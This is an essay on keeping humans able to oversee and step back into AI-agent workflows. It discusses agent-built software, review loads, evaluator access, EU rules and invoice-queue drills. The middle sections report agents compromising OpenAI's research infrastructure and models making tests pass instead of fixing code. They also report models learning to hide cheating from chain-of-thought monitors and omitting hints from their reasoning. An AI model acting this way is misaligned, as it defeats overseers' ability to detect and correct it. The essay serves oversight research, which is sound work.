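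The software has to work with services such as Slack, a workplace chat program, and Okta, which handles logins. Testing against the real services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the team had its agents build working imitations from each service's public documentation, as Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. The team checked each imitation with the software libraries that outside programmers use to connect to the real service. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the cycle continues until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

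Most cockpit automation came before the flight engineer's removal and helped bring it about. StrongDM's team banned human work at the start, then redesigned its testing to make the ban workable, so its case fits better with the claim that removing people drives redesign. But much of what the team then built was a new way for people to check the software.

StrongDM says that humans decide what the software should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. They can still watch the satisfaction scores and the simulated users. Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, reproduces a screen from the imitation Slack in which invented employees introduce themselves. The team also built CXDB, a program that stores the agents' conversations and tool output in a form nobody can later alter. Anyone returning to the work could therefore have the code and a history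 of how the agents wrote it.

That history could be very long. StrongDM's *Pyramid Summaries* describes one solution, in which each item has summaries of increasing length. An agent can skim hundreds of items at two words each and expand the interesting ones. The method helps models that can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and people could use the summaries too because they have the same difficulty.

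We don't know how well the software works. McCarthy gives no figures for faults found after release and no comparison with reviewed code. Willison saw working demonstrations after only three months, which is impressive, but they are weak evidence about rare security failures. The method may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month. He finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

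### When the builder and the judge make the same mistake

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects to having the same kind of model write the code and decide whether it works. A human tester is useful because they usually misunderstand different things than the programmer does.

Suppose agents introduce 100 faults. A judge that catches 90 per cent of them leaves ten. But if 30 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, it catches none of those and 63 of the other 70, which leaves 37. Running more scenarios won't help with the 30, because the judge will accept the wrong behaviour every time.

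StrongDM's method provides some protection against this. People help decide what the scenarios contain, and the agents didn't write the libraries used to check the imitation services. The Stanford article therefore exaggerates when it says that no human wrote the test behind a given output. But a scenario can only catch a problem that a person or an agent included in it. An imitation built from documentation may also miss the real service's undocumented behaviour.

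The article warns more broadly that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. This prediction is less likely to come true because the code is still in a language that programmers can read, and agents can often repair it themselves. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic describes its model Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

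People matter most when the agents can't find the fault or keep making it worse. Someone then has to understand unfamiliar code under pressure, perhaps after years without reading any. The engineer in Anthropic's example still has the authority to say no, but an engineer who sees only a summary and a request for approval is relying on a need-to-know display. If the diagnosis is wrong, the summary probably will be too.

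Like StrongDM, Mechanical Orchard argues for software that no human writes or reviews, and its *The Software Dark Factory* makes the case for replacing old business systems this way. The company, which sells this service, says the method is safe if customers know what they want and how to prove they got it. That should be easier for a replacement than for a new product, because the old system can supply the right answers. If the old payroll program and its replacement calculate the same pay for 50,000 employees, that is good evidence that the replacement works in ordinary cases, even if nobody has read either program.

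### How much people would have to read

Suppose agents make 400 changes a day of 200 lines each, or 80,000 lines in total. At 400 lines an hour, reading them all takes 200 hours, which would occupy 25 reviewers for eight hours each. Few people can read code carefully for that long. If four hours is a more realistic limit, the company needs 50 reviewers.

It could instead have people read only some of the changes.

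| What people read | Lines a day | Reviewers, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 80,000 | 25 |
| The riskiest tenth | 8,000 | 2.5 |
| A random 4 per cent | 3,200 | 1 |

Reading the riskiest tenth is probably the best use of a reviewer's time, but it works only if the changes are sorted correctly, because a dangerous change labelled as routine goes unread. Random reading avoids that problem but misses most faults. If four of each day's 400 changes are seriously wrong, one reviewer reading at random will come across one of them about every six working days.

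A person who returns after a long absence also has to understand the existing code. StrongDM's published code for CXDB, a small product, is about 32,000 lines by Willison's count, and one person could read it in two weeks. At that speed, ten people would need about three months to read a product with two million lines. If the agents kept working during those months, they would write or alter another five million lines. The readers would never catch up unless someone slowed the agents down, so re-entry may have to begin with a halt to new changes.

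These figures are illustrative, but agents already do a great deal of work at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) estimates that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human labour. The Rundown AI gives a later average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. More than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at the peak of a typical day.

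How long an agent runs does not measure the quality of its work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October agents working without human intervention completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The Rundown AI notes that researchers had changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may not explain the whole rise. If the other 54 per cent of tasks still fail, someone has to identify the failures.

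OpenAI's researchers have not stopped overseeing the work. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. But some contact between people had already declined. Several teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Staff reported that agents were very good at solving such problems. The change freed time, but the people who ran the equipment had presumably also learned from the sessions what kept going wrong with it.

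The tasks are also getting longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the time horizon would grow roughly tenfold in a year.

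Longer tasks do not always take longer to check. A person can confirm that a program now runs twice as fast without following the 27 hours of work behind it. But agents do worse on tasks that have no such test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human review is therefore most valuable for work that has no quick test, which is also the work that takes longest to review.

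Much of the extra code may not be worth reading. According to *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on software releases. Many of the lines may add little, or review may be holding up the releases.

### Stopping the work

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that runs the isolated software environments used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

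This case shows that people can keep control even when agents do most of the work. By OpenAI's own figures, agents were already running for more hours than its researchers worked. But people could still interrupt the training because so much of it passed through one service. They also had the access and authority to do so, and they didn't need to read the agents' code first.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model further because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by another 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Researchers had mostly moved the computers to other work. That may be safe if the danger lies in one model, but an overseer who wanted to slow everything down would have to restrict the computers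 themselves.

Shutting off a central service is also a better way to stop training than to stop many other jobs. Suppose one agent orders goods, another pays the supplier and a third tells the customer when to expect delivery. Switching them all off at once could leave paid invoices without matching orders. People can stop such a workflow safely only if its designers included points where every step is either complete or not yet started. Human approval used to create these points automatically, because all the work waited until a person responded.

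### Reasoning that happens to be readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It can show an overseer why an agent did something. For example, a model might write that it can't make the program work, so it will make the test pass instead. Someone who saw only the finished code might think the shortcut was an honest mistake.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to oversee AI models by reading their written reasoning is valuable but fragile. Today's models can do only a limited amount of computation before they produce each piece of text, so on hard problems they use what they have already written as working memory. People can usually read this reasoning because the models learned to write from human language. But developers mostly train models to reach correct answers, and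 the reasoning that works best for that may not stay readable.

The paper described several ways in which models' reasoning could become harder to monitor. If developers reward only results, models may drift into abbreviations or private codes. If developers penalise reasoning that looks bad, models may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. New kinds of model might also reason in lists of numbers and never put the intermediate steps into words. The paper recommended that developers measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored and consider this when deciding how to train and release the model.

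Experimental evidence for the second danger already existed. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, trained a model on programming tasks and tried to prevent cheating by penalising the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it, so overseers could no longer rely on its reasoning to detect the cheating.

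Later results were more encouraging. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and the reinforcement learning then in use on leading models had not noticeably made monitoring harder. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one while being easier to monitor, so developers may be able to keep this interface if they accept the extra computing power it requires.

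But readable reasoning can still leave out what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and found that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average. Such omissions may be less common when a task is so hard that the model has to write down its steps, and Korbak and colleagues were most hopeful about those tasks.

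All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how readable the reasoning of later models will be. Written reasoning survives largely because it helps models solve problems, just as the overhead switches in two-pilot airliners survived because they helped airlines keep aircraft in service. If developers find a faster way for models to solve problems, they will have to decide whether to keep written reasoning just so that people can read it.

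### Building a new interface afterwards

Organisations can also develop ways of inspecting an AI-run workflow that weren't available when people did the work. The most ambitious attempts examine a model's internal activity, which consists of huge arrays of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Researchers have developed tools that translate some of this activity into sentences, which might reveal something the model's written reasoning leaves out.

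In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to explain completely how a model works and was shifting towards safety research that could pay off within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was proving more practical. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on such tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

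A fluent translation can be wrong, and a reader may not be able to tell from the text alone. Similarly, the pilots of an MD-11 could not tell from the diagram alone whether a hydraulic system was leaking or a sensor had failed. Researchers can test a translation tool by giving a model a known secret and seeing whether the translation reveals it. If it does, that is good evidence that the tool can find that kind of secret, but weaker evidence that it can find problems nobody has thought to plant.

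These tools also need access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic has this access for its own models, but a company that rents a model over the internet generally doesn't. An overseer at that company may be able to read every message the agents exchange but still have to rely on the developer to examine what happens inside the model.

Simpler interfaces may be more useful to most organisations. Agents can explain old code in plain language, diagram which programs depend on one another, and answer questions about a particular change. Guan and colleagues found that asking a model follow-up questions, and showing a monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies, made the model easier to monitor. A flight engineer returning to a 767 could not have got this kind of explanation from the aircraft about what its automatic switches had been doing for the past year.

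McCarthy's argument about cost supports this too. He points out that programmers could always have built a complete imitation of a commercial service for testing, but it was too expensive for anyone to propose. Agents have made it routine, and they should make it cheaper to build screens and summaries for people who want to return to overseeing the work. An imitation service would also give them somewhere to practise, as a simulator does for pilots.

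Explanations written by agents can share the agents' mistakes, so a sensible overseer would sometimes pick a summary at random and read the code it describes. This requires someone who can still read code well, and the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment who had used an agent understood their own programs less. A new interface can replace a lost one fairly quickly, but the overseer using it would still need that skill.

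### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Adding people back to a software workflow should usually be much easier than adding them back to a machine. Boeing's workers had to rebuild about 30 early 767s, each slightly different from the last. A company that designs a better review screen can install identical copies in every office on the same afternoon. It can also test human oversight before restoring it, by running a second copy of the workflow in which people approve each step and comparing the results.

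Software teams can also undo a failed update, often by restoring the previous version within minutes. Most software can keep running in its current version while people stop the agents from changing it, whereas an aircraft's crew have to keep flying while they work out what is wrong. Customers of an access-control program, for example, can still log in during a month without updates, unless the fault is in the version they are using.

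However, going back gets harder as changes accumulate. Suppose someone discovers a fault ten working days after it entered the code. At 400 changes a day, the agents have made about 4,000 changes since. Restoring the old version would remove all of them, including urgent repairs. Removing only the bad change means finding everything that now relies on it.

A small version of this happened in mathematics. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI published a collection of AI-produced results on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts that day. The quick correction is encouraging, and withdrawing a manuscript is easy, but someone still had to trace which results relied on the mistake.

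Restoring old code also doesn't undo what the faulty version did. If the faulty version gave a stranger access to a company's files, restoring the old code can end that access but can't retrieve any copies the stranger made.

The comparison with aircraft is also too optimistic because AI-run workflows change faster. An airline's 727s changed little from year to year, so an engineer could return from a long absence and find nearly every switch in the same place. A reviewer who takes four weeks off from the imaginary company returns to 8,000 changes. Even if the reviewer is as skilled as before, their knowledge of the software is out of date, and an interface designed for this year's agents may not suit next year's.

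Making the agents work more slowly could limit this and is technically simple, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). An airline that wanted to keep its flight engineers had a similar problem, but it was trying to keep a salary and a seat, whereas a software company that wants people to read everything would have to slow its agents to human reading speed.

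## How can people keep the ability to step back in?

US airlines must keep a cockpit seat available for government inspectors, even on aircraft with no place for a flight engineer. The rule, *Observer's seat* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), covers every aeroplane an airline uses in commercial service, and the FAA decides the seat's location and equipment. The rule dates from 1964 and has lasted longer than the flight engineer's post.

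The rule has one exception, for some older aircraft with no more than 30 passenger seats that never had a spare seat in the cockpit. The Code of Federal Regulations lets their operators offer a forward passenger seat with a headset or speaker instead, where an inspector can listen to the crew but can hardly watch them. A separate rule for certain other operators of large aircraft, *Inspector's credentials*, gives inspectors "free and uninterrupted access" to the cockpit, although the captain can still exclude anyone in an emergency.

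The law therefore preserves a place for another person in the cockpit and part of the interface they would need. Inspectors keep their skills because the FAA employs them to inspect. The arrangement lasts because the seat is used regularly and an airline can't remove it to save money. But an inspector has no controls, and the rule doesn't help an airline that wants someone to run the fuel system.

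### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Two AI companies have recently given outsiders a similar position. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six evaluators have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as its own risk-assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise.

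Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators read the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto these conclusions, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which material falls into them.

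METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's 15 July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

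Readers still can't check the parts of a report that are withheld. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted METR report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

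OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read the raw written reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about internal-only models.

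Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, who describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

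| | Inspector on an airliner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal rule | Voluntary arrangement | Six-week agreement |
| Access | A seat whose position and equipment the FAA decides | Similar to the company's own risk staff | OpenAI approves the staff and each request for more access |
| Who sees the findings | The regulator | The public, apart from redactions | The public, apart from redactions and internal-only models; a board committee sees everything |

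Both companies can also decline outside scrutiny, which an airline can't. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. Anthropic has since said that by 15 December it will propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

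Evaluators would still have a difficult job even if they had a legal right to work inside AI companies. An FAA inspector can compare what a crew does with written procedures, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence the companies' decisions.

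Giving evaluators access also doesn't prepare them to take over. METR's staff may learn a great deal about how Anthropic trains its models without being able to run the training. They give outsiders a better view of the work, but stepping in still depends on the company's own employees.

### Waiting for permission

Employees with full access may still have little influence over an automated process that doesn't wait for them. Billings distinguished between management by consent, in which the automation acts only after a person agrees, and management by exception, in which it acts unless a person stops it.

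Suppose AI agents handle a company's supplier invoices. Under management by consent, a clerk approves each payment before the agents send it. Under management by exception, the agents list the day's payments at noon and at four o'clock send all those the clerk hasn't removed. If the clerk is ill, the first process stops and suppliers soon complain. The second continues, and people might not notice that the list went unread.

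Consent therefore protects the overseer's place better, but it takes time on every payment. Billings was also concerned that consent can become perfunctory. A clerk who has approved thousands of correct payments may start approving them without looking. With 400 approvals in an eight-hour day, the clerk has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the invoice. The company's records will then show that a person approved every payment, even if nobody checked them.

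The company can test how well the clerk catches faulty invoices by planting some and blocking those payments before they reach the bank. A clerk who approves 15 out of 20 is catching only a quarter of them. The company could then require the clerk's approval only for new suppliers, changed bank details and large sums, which would give the clerk time to read each invoice. The clerk should also check a random sample of the rest, in case the rules miss a dangerous payment.

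### Keeping people in practice

Companies can protect the ability to step back in with several measures, none of which is enough by itself.

| Measure | What it preserves | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls | Part of the interface | Space, maintenance and testing | The controls remain after people forget how to use them |
| Readable records | Knowledge of what has happened | Time to write and check explanations | They become too long, or describe the work wrongly |
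| Limits on pace | Habitability | Lost output | Managers relax them in a busy week and never restore them |
| Staff who regularly do the work | Skill and working access | Wages and slower work | Staff see only easy cases |
| Practice returns | Skill, and knowledge of what is missing | Disruption and mistakes | Staff prepare for the drill but not for a real failure |
| Removal in reversible stages | The old arrangement, for a time | Running two arrangements at once | The old one stops working before anyone needs it |

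Manual controls last longest when somebody has another use for them, as with the MD-11's manual mode and the driving desks on Docklands trains. A company could keep its old invoice screen in use by having clerks enter the invoices that the agents reject. If the screen exists only for emergencies, programmers may break it without noticing when they change the database behind it.

A useful record of a payment might list the supplier, the amount, the matching order, the evidence of delivery and the reason for any unusual decision. A clerk could read it in under a minute. Someone should still check a few of these records against the original documents each week.

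The company can slow down only the steps that are hard to undo, since slowing the whole process would be expensive. The agents could read and match invoices at full speed but send payments only once a day. This would give staff several hours to spot a problem and a safe point at which to stop. Suppliers would seldom notice the delay. In a business that has to answer customers within seconds, even a short pause might be too disruptive.

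Regular work can also take fairly little time. Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive each day, and the company gives a random 2 per cent to four experienced clerks, who can each process ten an hour. Each clerk handles five a day, which takes half an hour. The team spends two hours a day in total on work the agents could have done, but its logins, software and knowledge of the process stay in use.

Random cases alone won't prepare the clerks for rare ones. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, each clerk will see one every 200 working days on average. The company needs to add practice cases, including past mistakes by agents and examples of fraud. It also needs to replace clerks who leave, since two resignations can remove half the experience of a team of four.

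Removing overseers in stages lets people find problems while the old arrangement still works. For the first three months, the agents could propose payments while clerks still made them. The agents could then pay invoices below 1,000 from established suppliers, and take on larger ones later. Before each stage, managers should write down what would make them go back, such as a certain number of duplicate payments. Otherwise, they will tend to explain away each new problem.

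Going back is also possible only while the people and software from the earlier stage can still do the work. If the agents change how the company stores invoices during the second stage, the software from the first may no longer be able to read them. Managers should therefore sometimes return to the earlier stage for a day, even when everything is going well.

### European rules on oversight and exit

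European law requires some of these measures. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person should get credit. Developers have to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
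- interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

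Together, the two articles cover interface, skill and authority quite well. They are vaguer about habitability, because neither limits how many decisions one person can oversee. They would probably not cover the invoice process, because paying suppliers isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

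Financial firms already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare an exit strategy for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to clients. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move its data to another supplier or bring the service in-house.

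DORA comes closer than Article 14 to requiring people to actually step back in, because firms must document their exit plans, review them periodically and make sure they are "sufficiently tested". They must also test their business continuity plans at least once a year. But a bank could meet the exit requirement without having people do the work, either by moving the work from one company's AI agents to another's or by bringing the service in-house and running agents on its own computers.

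A company could comply with Article 14 without asking its overseers to take over a live process, and a bank could test its exit plan under DORA without finding out whether its staff can still do the job. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent unsafe decisions or dependence on a single supplier. A company that relies on people as its backup also has to test whether they can take over.

### Testing a return to the invoice queue

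Suppose the invoice company has relied on agents for two years. It still receives 1,000 invoices a day, and four former clerks now have other jobs in the finance department. The company wants to know whether the clerks could take over from the agents.

At nine in the morning, a finance manager stops the agents. The manager should do this without help from the engineers who built the workflow, because the test should also show whether the manager has the authority to stop them and knows how to use it. Payments already with the bank go through, and no new ones start. Someone saves a copy of the queue, then gives the clerks the live queue.

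The clerks first work out which invoices are paid, waiting or blocked, and which are urgent. An examiner compares their answers with the saved copy, and this stage ends when the answers are correct. The clerks then process real invoices, and the examiner checks each payment before the bank receives it. The table shows one possible set of results.

| Measure | How the company measures it | Result |
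|---|---|---|
| Time to understand the state | From the stop until the clerks' account matches the saved copy | Two hours |
| Throughput | Invoices completed per clerk per hour | Ten |
| Error rate | Mistakes found by the examiner | Six in 240 invoices |
| Missing access | Logins, permissions and records that clerks need but can't get | Five items |

With six hours left in the working day, the four clerks complete 240 invoices and leave 760. On later days they could work all eight hours and complete 320, so the backlog would grow by 680 a day. After 20 working days it would reach 13,680. The company would need 13 clerks to keep up with new invoices, and more to clear the backlog.

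The four clerks could still help. If only 150 of each day's invoices need payment that week, they could pay those first and use the remaining time on others. Most suppliers might wait 30 days. The clerks could then protect the company from its worst problems for about a month, which may be long enough to repair the agents or hire help. The test gives managers a realistic idea of what their human backup can do and for how long.

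Six errors in 240 is 2.5 per cent, but such a small sample is consistent with a true rate between about 1 and 5 per cent. The company could run the same invoices through a disconnected copy of the agents and compare the results. If the agents made two errors, the difference from the clerks' six could easily be due to chance. The size of the errors also matters, because one payment of 200,000 to a fraudster is worse than six invoices charged to the wrong department.

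The list of access that people lack may be the most useful result. Perhaps two clerks' bank logins have lapsed, one supplier's website accepts only the agents' credentials, nobody present can approve more than 50,000, and the reasons for blocked payments appear only as codes. The company could fix most of these problems within days, and would rather discover them on a quiet day than during a real failure.

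The test also includes restarting the agents. If a clerk has paid an invoice but the agents' records still show it as waiting, the agents may pay it again. The staff should compare their own records with the agents' before the agents resume, and watch the first payments afterwards.

An announced drill is the safest way to start, but it will make the company look better prepared than it is, since people will check their logins the day before. Later drills should come without warning. They should also sometimes include a hidden fault, such as a week of duplicate payments the agents made to one supplier, because clerks who process new invoices well might still miss a problem in the records they inherited.

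Two drills a year would take eight days of clerks' time, plus the examiner's time and any delays. These are part of the readiness cost, and whether the drills are worthwhile depends on how likely the company is to need its clerks. A company that could pay all its suppliers a week late may not need drills.

### When the human is there only in name

Keeping a person in the process can make an organisation less safe if it encourages managers to trust a system they would otherwise have restricted. Ben Green makes this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what such policies expect. The policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those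 algorithms cause.

Aviation provides some support for his argument. Billings describes warning devices that designers added as a second line of defence, in case pilots missed a step. After years of reliable service, the devices had in practice become the first line of defence. Crews of a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas apparently failed to check that their aircraft were correctly set up for take-off. The devices that should have warned them didn't work, and both aircraft crashed. The 727 had a flight engineer as well as two pilots, so a larger crew didn't prevent the same mistake.

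In both accidents, each safeguard appeared to make the other less necessary. Something similar could happen with the invoices. The agents' designers might accept a higher error rate because a clerk approves every payment, while the clerk might approve payments quickly because the agents are usually right. Together, the two checks might protect the organisation less than a single check that people took seriously.

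Other evidence suggests that people can resist a faulty system. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave staff a risk score for each reported family. A technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

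Besides the score, those staff could consider what the caller had said and other information about the family, and they made such decisions every day. They therefore had an interface, skill and at least some authority. This was only one office, and although staff tended to ignore wrong scores, they may not have caught all of them. But the case shows that overseers don't inevitably fail.

Green's objection is therefore most convincing when an organisation assumes that oversight works because it has appointed an overseer, and less so when it has measured what that person can do. Green doesn't conclude that governments should simply remove human overseers. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its planned oversight would work, and that the public then be able to review the case.

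A re-entry test could provide some of that evidence, but a pass can also create false assurance. Clerks who pass in June may fail in December, after the agents have changed the records and two of the team have left. The company should give each result an expiry date and repeat the test earlier if there is a major change. An outsider should run it at least occasionally, because managers who want to show that their backup works may choose an easy day.

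If the clerks fail, the company can retrain them, restore their access or hire more people. It can also reduce what depends on them, for example by capping the agents' payments or keeping a simpler program ready to take over. If none of that is worth the money, managers should plan as if nobody can step in, and stop counting a clerk's approval as a check when the clerk has no time to read the invoice.
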